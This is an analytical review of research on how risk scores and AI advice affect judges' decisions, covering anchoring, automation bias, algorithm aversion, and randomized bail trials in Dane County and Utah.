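The meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues gives the best estimate of how large the effect is in legal decisions. It pools 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The researchers counted 2,177 participants as legal professionals, including 244 law students. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

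| Comparison | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Lay people | Legal professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The corrected figures account for weak results that researchers and journals probably left unpublished. With an effect of 0.40, a typical person who saw an anchor answers further in its direction than about two-thirds of those who saw none. Professionals were slightly less susceptible than lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant, so legal training offers little protection, if any.

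Two of the more detailed results matter for courts that use risk scores. Anchors affected people even when the answer had to fall within fixed limits, such as a legal minimum and maximum sentence, so a sentencing range does not remove the problem. Irrelevant anchors also had almost as large an effect as relevant ones, compared with no anchor (0.52 against 0.59). If people had weighed each figure by how informative it was, they would have ignored the irrelevant ones.

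The meta-analysis also has serious limits. Results varied widely between studies, more than chance would explain, which makes the correction for publication bias uncertain. Many of the experiments were small. The dice experiment had 52 participants, and its companion with practicing judges and prosecutors had 39. All of the experiments used made-up cases, often described in a page or two, where a number stands out more than it would in a long file. The evidence that anchoring exists in legal decisions is strong, but the size of the effect in a real courtroom is much less certain.

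Anchoring also appears in research outside the law. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, found a large average effect that stayed large after a correction for publication bias. It also found that numbers people merely happened to see had little or no effect. A risk score is different because the court gives it to the judge to consider.

### Judges already have other anchors

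These experiments usually compare judges who see an anchor with judges who see a different one or none. In a real hearing, the judge has almost always been given a figure already. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, cites a 1975 study of how judges set bail. The judges said they considered many factors, but they appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

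A risk score might therefore compete with the prosecutor's figure rather than distort an otherwise neutral judgment. If the score is more accurate than that figure, anchoring on it could improve the judge's estimate, even though it is still a bias.

It is less clear that the first figure has the most influence. Englich suggested that defendants might be better off if the defense spoke before the prosecution, because her studies found that even defense attorneys moved their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand without realizing it. But when *Combined anchoring* (2021) tested this with 475 German law students, both sides' recommendations influenced the sentence and their order made no difference. The results best fit the idea that each recommendation influenced different people. Moving a risk score further down the printout might therefore achieve little by itself, although judges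 in a hearing may respond differently from law students reading a file.

### When the official figure is wrong

In court records, judges' sentences tend to follow prosecutors' requests. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because prosecutors ask for more in worse cases, and a judge who never heard the request would also be harsher in those cases. To isolate the effect of the figure, researchers need to compare cases with the same facts but different requested sentences.

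Under sentencing guidelines, someone calculates a recommended sentence from facts such as the offense and the defendant's record, and the judge sees the result. Occasionally that person makes a mistake, and the judge receives an official figure that is accidentally too high or too low for the defendant. Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined such cases in a 2012 study. If judges relied only on the facts, the mistake would not change the sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study among those whose court data are consistent with anchoring.

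This natural experiment is closer to the use of AI in courts than experiments with dice are, because the judges were deciding real cases, the figure came with official approval, and the correct answer could in principle be worked out from the same facts. A wrong entry in a risk assessment creates the same situation.

The judges may still have been reasonable, since guideline calculations are usually correct and judges who do not know that a particular one is wrong have good reason to give it weight. But that does not help a defendant whose sentence is too long because of an arithmetic error. If the case for human review is that judges will catch mistakes, it should be assessed by whether they caught this one.

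### Do risk scores act as anchors?

In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo published two experiments on how COMPAS scores affect people's predictions. Both used 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The participants were US workers, not judges, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read a short profile of each defendant, rated the risk, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Each received $1, plus $2 if more than 65 percent of their predictions were correct.

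In the first experiment, 225 people took part in three equal groups. One group saw only the defendants' profiles, another also saw their real COMPAS scores, and a third saw the profiles and scores along with the Loomis ruling's warning about minority offenders. The groups' predictions were correct 54.2, 51.0 and 53.5 percent of the time, and the differences were not statistically significant. COMPAS alone was correct for 65 percent of the defendants, yet seeing its scores did not measurably improve people's predictions, with or without the court's warning.

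The follow-up experiment showed that the scores did influence participants. Vaccaro and Waldo kept the same defendants but altered every score, subtracting three points for one group and adding three for the other, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants' own ratings averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores. The researchers report an average anchoring index of 57 percent. Dividing the 2.08-point difference in ratings by six gives only 35 percent, but the altered scores were less than six points apart for defendants near either end of the scale, which raises the index.

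These two results are compatible because accuracy in the first experiment depended on yes-or-no predictions, and a person's rating can move by two points without changing their prediction from no to yes. When a score does change predictions, it may correct some errors and cause others. Vaccaro and Waldo also suggest that COMPAS and untrained people may not have had different strengths to combine, since earlier research had found that they perform similarly on this task.

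The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used untrained people, a few lines of text per defendant, and a tool that produces a single number. Other early laboratory work suggested a weaker influence. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study, also from 2019, in which people changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases. A changed prediction is a stricter measure than a shift in a rating, and people who already agree with the advice have nothing to change. Even so, they conclude that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on judges' actual pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them.

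More recent AI tools can also anchor judges without giving a figure. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, argues that a ruling depends on many small choices, such as how to frame the issue and which facts deserve attention. An AI system that analyzes a dispute makes these choices in seconds and presents only a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than invented facts. She does not test her argument with an experiment, but it is consistent with the theory of selective recall. The anchoring index cannot measure this kind of influence because calculating it requires a suggested figure.

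### Telling bias from sensible updating

Vaccaro and Waldo describe their participants' response to the altered scores as a cognitive bias, but their results do not show that it was one. The participants could not have known that the scores were altered, and the real scores predicted crime better than the participants did. They may have been right to move their estimates towards the scores they saw, and might even have done better to move further.

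A simple formula helps to separate the two. Let *P* be the estimate a judge would make alone, *A* the advice, and *J* the judge's final estimate:

*J* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wA*

The weight *w* measures how far a judge moves towards the advice, from 0 for a judge who ignores it to 1 for a judge who adopts it. When two similar groups see different anchors, *P* is the same on average in both and cancels out, so the anchoring index estimates *w*. The index was about 0.5 in the dice experiment. The judges who did not see the $75,000 motion provide an estimate of *P*. Those who saw it moved $367,000 of the $1,174,000 between that estimate and the anchor, so *w* was about 0.31.

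The best weight depends on how accurate the judge and the advice are. If their errors are unrelated, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the final estimate is most accurate on average when

*w* = (judge's typical error)² ÷ [(judge's typical error)² + (advice's typical error)²]

where the typical error is the root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. A more accurate adviser deserves more weight, and an adviser who is merely guessing deserves almost none. Only a weight above the best one is anchoring. A weight below it is also a mistake, but in the opposite direction, and one possible cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount good advice because it comes from a machine.

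Suppose a judge thinks that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of missing court, and a tool puts the chance at 50 percent. After seeing the tool's figure, the judge settles on 38 percent, which is a weight of 0.6. Whether this is bias depends on facts that nobody can see in the decision itself:

- If the judge's typical error is 20 percentage points and the tool's is 10, the best weight is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, and the best estimate is 44 percent. The judge has moved too little.
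- If the judge's typical error is 10 points and the tool's is 20, the best weight is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, and the best estimate is 26 percent. The judge has moved too far.

When the judge is more accurate than the tool, giving the tool's estimate too much weight can make the advice harmful. A judge who always gives it a weight of 0.6 will have a typical error of about 12.6 points, compared with 10 points without the tool. At the best weight of 0.2, the error would fall to about 8.9 points. In this example, any weight above 0.4 would leave the judge worse off than never seeing the tool's estimate.

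The calculation assumes that the judge and the tool make unrelated errors, which is unlikely when both rely on the defendant's criminal record. Correlated errors make the advice less useful as a second opinion. If the correlation between their errors in the second case were 0.5, the best weight for the advice would fall from 0.2 to zero.

Real risk scores contain some information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that measured how well six pretrial tools distinguish defendants who go on to miss court or reoffend from those who do not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. But the best weight to give a score also depends on how accurate judges are, and comparisons of judges with tools have had mixed results, so nobody can say that a judge who moves halfway towards a score has moved too far.

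This limits what the existing studies can show. The dice experiment is clear evidence of bias because a random number should have no effect on an estimate. The award on a television show should also have none, and the $75,000 motion almost none. Studies of prosecutors' demands and plaintiffs' claims separate bias from updating less clearly, since a lawyer's figure may reflect something about the case. The miscalculated guidelines show that judges can carry an official error into their decisions, but not that they gave the guidelines too much weight.

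A study of AI advice could separate them if it recorded each judge's estimate before showing the advice, varied the advice, and then compared the judge's estimates before and after the advice with the actual outcome. The Dane County trial compared decisions made with and without scores, so it tested whether the scores improved decisions, not how much weight judges gave them. Even a well-designed study of bail could not observe what the defendants who stayed in jail would have done if released.

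The problem is harder for sentences and damages, because no later event shows whether eight months was the right punishment for a shoplifter. Researchers can still show that a figure influences judges, and can detect bias when the figure is random or irrelevant. But if an AI system suggests a sentence based on similar cases, deciding how closely a judge should follow it requires a view about what a just sentence is, as well as data.

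## Automation bias and the opposite error of ignoring good advice

Anchoring shifts an estimate that a reviewer is forming, but a reviewer can also accept an answer without forming an estimate. A clerk who sees that a program has marked a legal condition "Satisfied" may copy the answer without checking it. This is automation bias, and it has two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, as when a judge demands cash bail because of a score that includes someone else's conviction. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a clerk who relies on a program to check for proof that the defendant received the lawsuit papers will let a case without that proof go ahead if the program overlooks it.

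Anchoring cannot explain errors of omission, because a system that flags nothing gives the reviewer nothing to anchor on. These errors may also be harder to prevent. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one set of experiments on spotting objects in images, people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm, which shows them where to look.

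The opposite error is algorithm aversion, or discounting good machine advice. A judge who ignores every risk score avoids automation bias but gains nothing when the scores are right. Papers differ on which error is worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) says automation bias is often more dangerous, while *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of US military cadets and the general public, argues that aversion can do equal harm. Which is worse depends on how often the tool is right and how well reviewers do without it.

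### From aviation to public administration

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s through research on aviation. Studies of flying and of monitoring tasks found both forms of the error, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers later looked for it in medicine, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgment 26 percent more likely.

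Public administration is closer to the work of courts, but there is less evidence from it. Romeo and Conti place only three of their 35 experiments in this field, and the results conflict. In one, participants assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to go along with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. The other two, on decisions about teachers' contracts and on police officers' assessments of crimes, found no automation bias. Participants instead tended to follow advice that matched what they already believed.

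People who use advice selectively are unreliable reviewers, even though they do not defer to the machine. They will catch an error that contradicts their expectations but miss one that confirms them.

### What makes reviewers defer

Romeo and Conti conclude that heavy workloads and time pressure make automation bias more likely because checking takes attention. Earlier research that they summarize also found the bias in people who had only one task, especially when the output was hard to check. A judge with a single case file may therefore show the bias too, particularly when reviewing a risk score, which is much harder to check than a quoted passage.

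People become less careful when a tool has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A clerk who has checked two hundred correct answers has good reason to expect another. But this means that if a court improves its tool, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

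Reviewers also consider who will take the blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake when a recommendation supports their decision. Fear of blame can therefore help defendants the tool rates as low risk and hurt those it rates as high risk.

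A judge who defers for this reason may have checked the case carefully and noticed the error, so training judges to spot errors would not solve the problem. It is less clear whether making reviewers accountable would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias, but a hiring experiment in Romeo and Conti's review found that stressing people's responsibility did not significantly increase their checking. This may be because a reminder in an experiment does not change who would suffer for a mistake.

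### Measuring over-reliance

Frequent agreement with a tool does not prove that judges defer to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a mathematical model of judges who see pretrial scores. In the model, judges' decisions match the recommendations at least as often as the judges actually follow them.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation in a case the reviewer would have decided correctly alone. To measure it, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and how reviewers decide similar cases without the tool.

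Suppose a tool is right in 90 percent of cases. Reviewers working alone are right in 85 percent of all cases, and in 80 percent of the cases the tool gets wrong. When they use the tool, they accept 97 percent of its right outputs and catch 60 percent of its wrong ones. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the numbers of wrong decisions are:

| Who decides | Tool right (900 cases) | Tool wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
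|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewers alone | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Reviewers with the tool | 27 | 40 | 67 |

Accuracy rises from 85 percent to 93.3 percent (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.933). The reviewers and the tool together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. But in the 100 cases the tool gets wrong, wrong decisions double from 20 to 40. Unaided reviewers would have decided 80 of these cases correctly, and with the tool, reviewers now get at least 20 of those 80 wrong. The over-reliance rate is therefore at least 25 percent.

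At least 20 litigants receive a wrong decision who would have received a correct one without the tool. They cannot know this, because nobody decided their cases without it. The court could reply that it now makes fewer than half as many mistakes. That is a strong defense if the tool's errors fall at random, since every litigant's chance of a wrong decision then drops from 15 percent to 6.7 percent.

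The defense is much weaker if the errors repeatedly fall on the same kinds of people, such as those who share a name with someone who has a criminal record. When the tool is wrong about such a person, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 20 to 40 percent. The court has become less accurate for these people, and greater accuracy for everyone else does not compensate them.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the review works. If these reviewers accepted 97 percent of the tool's correct outputs but caught none of its errors, they would be right in 87.3 percent of cases. They are right in 85 percent when they work alone, so the court could report an improvement even though the review had failed as a safeguard.

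Making reviewers more suspicious of an AI tool would help some litigants and hurt others. Suppose the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers catch 60 percent of its wrong outputs and accept 97 percent of its right ones. They make 67 wrong decisions, 40 in cases where the tool was wrong and 27 in cases where it was right. If a warning leads them to catch 75 percent of wrong outputs but accept only 93 percent of right ones, the 40 falls to 25, but the 27 rises to 63, and the total rises to 88. A court would have to decide whether protecting more people from the tool's errors is worth 21 more wrong decisions overall.

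These calculations require knowing the right answer. For a checklist, an auditor can usually find it in the documents, but in bail decisions no one knows it for the defendants who stayed in jail.

### An early experiment on bail predictions

The 7 percent figure that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite for changed predictions comes from *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). Like Vaccaro and Waldo's experiments, this study is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers recruited 103 people online who had reported serving on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted which would commit another crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. They knew that the program was right for 68 percent of defendants in general.

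Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. But in 3,692 cases they already agreed with the program. In the other 1,458, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23 percent of the time.

Participants would have done better if they had switched to the program's answer more often. The paper's counts imply that the program was right about 38 of these 50 defendants, or 76 percent, but participants' accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 percent. Those figures imply that about 230 of the 390 changes corrected a mistake and about 160 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

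This shows that people underused good advice, but not that they were averse to algorithms, since they might have underused a human's advice just as much. Other research is mixed on whether people give less weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice labeled as statistical influenced people much less than advice labeled as human. Rosbach and colleagues cite evidence that people typically move about 30 percent of the way towards another person's advice, but about 45 percent of the way towards an algorithm's.

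In follow-up experiments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to make participants use the advice more. Revealing the correct answer after each case and paying people for correct predictions had no discernible effect. Paying them a little whenever they agreed with the program, whether or not it was right, roughly doubled the share of predictions they changed. Each condition had only 20 participants, but the result fits the idea that people defer more when agreement is the safer choice for them.

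### Pathologists and a wrong estimate

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring separately in the same decisions. They showed 28 pathology experts 20 images of tissue and asked what percentage of the cells were tumor cells. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

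To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been on the correct side alone switched to the AI's side when the AI was wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been on the wrong side alone switched to the AI's side when the AI was right. Switches to the AI's side were therefore wrong more often than right, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. The 7 percent is a share of all estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among the AI's errors alone would be higher.

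To measure anchoring, the researchers calculated how much weight the experts' final estimates gave to their own earlier estimates (0.55) and to the AI's (0.44). The AI's weight is not clearly too high, since the best weight depends on how accurate each was. It fell to 0.30 when the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the expert's own, so the experts were somewhat able to recognize bad advice but did not disregard it.

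To see how the two measures differ, suppose the true figure is 15 percent and the AI's estimate is 40 percent. An expert who moves from 10 to 20 percent has shifted towards the AI's estimate but is still on the correct side of the threshold. An expert who moves from 20 to 30 percent has shifted by the same amount but crossed the threshold, which counts as automation bias.

Time pressure increased the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias was no more frequent under time pressure, with 19 cases in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. With so few cases, that increase could easily be chance. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may have occurred because people give different answers when they look at the same image twice.

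The study gives courts reason to worry that experienced professionals working in their own field will sometimes abandon a correct answer for a machine's wrong one. The effect of time pressure is also relevant to judges and clerks with heavy caseloads. But the 7 percent rate cannot be applied to courts, because it depends on how accurate this AI and these experts were and on how many images were close to the threshold.

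The task was also very different from judging, because the experts made quick visual estimates, while a judge hears two sides, and a defense attorney may point out the tool's error. On the other hand, the experts had worked out their own answers two weeks earlier. A judge who sees a score at the start of a case may never form an independent view, in which case there is no earlier answer to show that the judge deferred to the score.

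### Experts, skeptics and judges

Reviews disagree about how much expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. These four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used online workers with little reason to try hard. The survey suggests that much of the apparent bias comes from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's output. If so, many laboratory experiments exaggerate the danger in courts.

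Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, a routine task for them. The most experienced were right 82 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Experience helped but did not come close to removing the problem. It also seemed to protect only against errors of commission, as errors of omission were similar at every level of experience.

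Skepticism about AI may offer less protection against automation bias than people expect. In another experiment in the review, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but relied on it anyway.

Knowing about AI may help people use its advice well, but knowing only a little could be worse than knowing nothing. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 9,000 people identified aircraft with AI advice. Those who knew least about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most used it best. A short training course might therefore lead judges who distrust AI to trust it too readily.

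Evidence from courts points more towards ignoring advice than deferring to it. An account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in one US state. Judges routinely ignored a risk tool that they called "useless" and "a waste of time", and some officials did not know their courts were supposed to be using it. This is algorithm aversion only if the tool's advice was good. Bail judges elsewhere seem to have rejected good advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

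Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on risk tools. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the tool's influence declined over time. This evidence conflicts with the warnings from medical and laboratory research, and it deserves weight because it concerns real judges.

A judge who often overrides recommendations can still rely on them too much, by rejecting many good ones while accepting some bad ones that an unaided judge would have avoided. The court evidence also comes mostly from simple risk scores that are often wrong. Judges who have learned to ignore those scores may be less careful with a newer tool that is nearly always right.

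## Whether judges given risk scores make fewer mistakes

Courts adopted risk scores in the hope that judges would make better bail decisions. Researchers have to count judges' mistakes to test this, but they can't tell which detentions were needless because they can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the outcome, or "label", exists only for the defendants a judge selected for release.

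If a judge noticed something that the record leaves out, researchers can't assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with the same record. Suppose two men have identical records, and the judge jails one of them because he threatened a witness. The other man's good behavior after release is poor evidence of what the jailed man would have done, and researchers who relied on it might count a sensible decision as a mistake.

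Judges also consider factors other than risk. A judge might release a fairly risky defendant because no one else can look after the defendant's children. If the defendant then misses court, a researcher who looks only at missed court dates will conclude that the judge predicted badly, even though the judge knew the risk and released her for the children's sake. This is called the omitted payoff problem, and it is worse for sentencing than for bail because judges also consider punishment and deterrence when sentencing.

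### The case for algorithmic gains

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known attempt to deal with both problems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the method. The researchers studied bail decisions in a place where judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest, which left less room for other motives. The court assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

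They then simulated letting a machine learning program make the decisions. The program could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 percent risk. The judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They released high-risk people accused of something minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

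Rambachan later analyzed the same data using weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved results, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better depended on how one weighed the harm of crime against the harm of jail.

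These simulations compare a judge alone with a tool alone. In court, a judge almost always sees the tool's output and then decides. A tool that outperforms judges may still fail to help them, because they may ignore its good advice and follow its bad advice.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomized trial of a risk score with judges deciding real cases tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Scientists developed it with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures, and dozens of US jurisdictions now use it. The designers appear to have estimated the weights of its nine factors with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into recommendations.

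Imai and colleagues randomized cases by case number. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated scores for all of them, but the judge received the printout only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how this design gets around the selective labels problem. Consider all the defendants who would have no new arrest if released on a signature. The judge either releases them, which is correct, or requires cash from them, which is a false positive. Because the groups are random, the share of such defendants should be the same in both. If the judge correctly releases more of them in one group, there must be fewer false positives in that group:

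change in false positives = −(change in correct releases)

Nobody can say how many false positives there were in either group, but the difference between the groups follows from outcomes that everyone can see. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests illustrate the calculation:

| Judge's decision and outcome | Without scores (943 cases) | With scores (948 cases) | Change in percentage points |
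|---|---|---|---|
| Signature release, new arrest (false negative) | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) | −1.07 |
| Signature release, no new arrest (correct) | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) | +0.67 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) | +0.39 |

When judges had risk scores, false negatives fell by 1.07 points and false positives by 0.67 points, so the overall error rate fell by 1.74 points. But the margin of error on this simple comparison is about 7 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

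Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a slightly updated version of the data, adjusting for defendants' characteristics, and found no significant change in the overall error rate, false positives or false negatives. They describe their estimates as relatively precise. Adjustment can narrow the margin of error somewhat, but the counts above suggest that the trial could have missed a change of several percentage points in either direction.

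The scores affected the judge's decisions. Without them, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in just over 30 percent of cases. When the judge saw the recommendation, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), too large a change to put down to chance. In most disagreements, the tool was harsher than the judge. According to the 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 20.7 percent of all defendants in the group without scores were people the judge released but for whom the tool would have recommended cash bail.

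It is harder to establish whether the tool would have done better alone, because it did not set bail for any group of defendants. When the judge required cash from someone the tool would have released without it, the outcome of the tool's decision is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would have needlessly required cash from substantially more people than the judge did, without a significant reduction in false negatives.

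Someone who cares much more about preventing crime than about needless bail might still prefer the tool. To test this, the researchers varied how bad a false positive was relative to a false negative, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. The judge was clearly better if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that, neither was clearly better. The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, which was likewise harsher than the judge and required cash needlessly more often. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

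The trial has two serious limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues attribute the decisions in both groups to "the same human judge", so the results may reflect the habits of one person or very few people. A judge who saw the printout in half of the cases could also have learned which facts most affected the tool's scores and used that knowledge in the other half. This would make the groups more alike and hide some of the tool's effect. The researchers assume no such learning occurred, and some evidence supports that assumption.

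The data are also incomplete. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a planned follow-up of two years, but the published results cover 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months, about 40 percent of the enrolled cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their results illustrate a method and are not the trial's final analysis. Kosuke Imai's list of publications included no final report in December 2026.

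### Why a score can change decisions without improving them

A rise of 5.6 points in agreement amounts to about 53 of the 948 cases in which the judge saw the scores. The overall share of defendants who had to pay cash barely changed, so the scores must have moved some defendants from release to cash and a similar number from cash to release. If the true error rate stayed the same, about half of these changes corrected a mistake and the other half introduced one. The margin of error is wide enough that nearly all of the changes could have been improvements, or nearly all mistakes.

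One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the score gave the judge little new information. It summarizes a criminal record, which the judge could often learn about from the prosecutor.

The judge may also have responded to the recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue that people can treat a recommendation as a default and be reluctant to depart from it, as when a judge hesitates to release someone the tool has rated high risk. This is consistent with Albright's evidence from Kentucky that recommendations reduce the blame judges expect for mistakes. A judge who follows recommendations to avoid blame will follow them whether they are good or bad.

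It is also possible that the judge used the tool's information well but the recommendation set too low a threshold for cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in which showing the recommendation would have reduced errors, and found it worth showing only when the defendant had relatively high scores for both missing court and new crime, as well as the flag for violence. Showing it in just those cases would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

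### A second trial, in Utah

The same assessment had a different effect in Utah, where judges were much stricter. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The judges made their first decision from an online file, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak. The researchers again chose at random which defendants' assessments the judge would see.

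In Utah, the tool was more lenient than the judges. Judges released 23.6 percent of defendants without requiring cash when they had the assessment, compared with 18.3 percent when they did not. The share of cases in which they disagreed with the tool's recommendation fell from 57.7 to 51.7 percent. This 6-point change is close to the one in Dane County, but in Utah it came almost entirely from extra releases.

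The published percentages allow the same subtraction as in Dane County. Releases followed by a new arrest within two years rose from 2.2 to 3.0 percent of all cases, and releases with no new arrest rose from 16.1 to 20.6 percent. False positives (needless demands for cash) therefore fell by about 4.5 points, and the overall error rate fell by about 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, judges who saw the assessment made fewer mistakes. This holds as long as a needless demand for cash is at least about a fifth as bad as a release followed by a new arrest.

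This does not show that the assessment helped judges tell safe defendants from dangerous ones. About 16 percent of the additional people they released were arrested again, which is close to the rate for all defendants in the group without scores. The estimate is rough, but it suggests the judges might have done about as well by picking the additional people at random. They were so strict that almost any increase in leniency would have reduced errors.

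The Utah researchers also question what should count as a mistake. The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again if released. But some people will be arrested again whether or not they pay bail, so requiring cash from them achieves nothing. For others it may backfire, for example by putting them under financial strain. *Triage Score* proposes judging each decision by what would have happened under every option open to the judge. Under this approach, whether judges did better with the assessment depended on how bad the researchers assumed cash bail and new crimes to be. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the stronger the case for showing judges the assessment.

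### Judges who beat the algorithm

Researchers need to compare decisions at the same release rate to separate judges' skill from their leniency. Angelova and colleagues did this for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges received a risk report with a recommendation, which they overrode in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

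For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers asked how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores instead. Because the release rates were the same, a judge could do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by being more lenient than its designers.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the selective labels problem arises again. The researchers relied on the judges' rotating shifts, which assigned cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the researchers could see how almost all such defendants behaved. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of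 100 percent. Other ways of estimating the misconduct rate at that point gave similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The judges jailed 17 percent of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those they released was 15.9 percent. Releasing everyone would have lowered that rate to an estimated 14.7 percent, but total misconduct would have risen from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants because more people would have been free.

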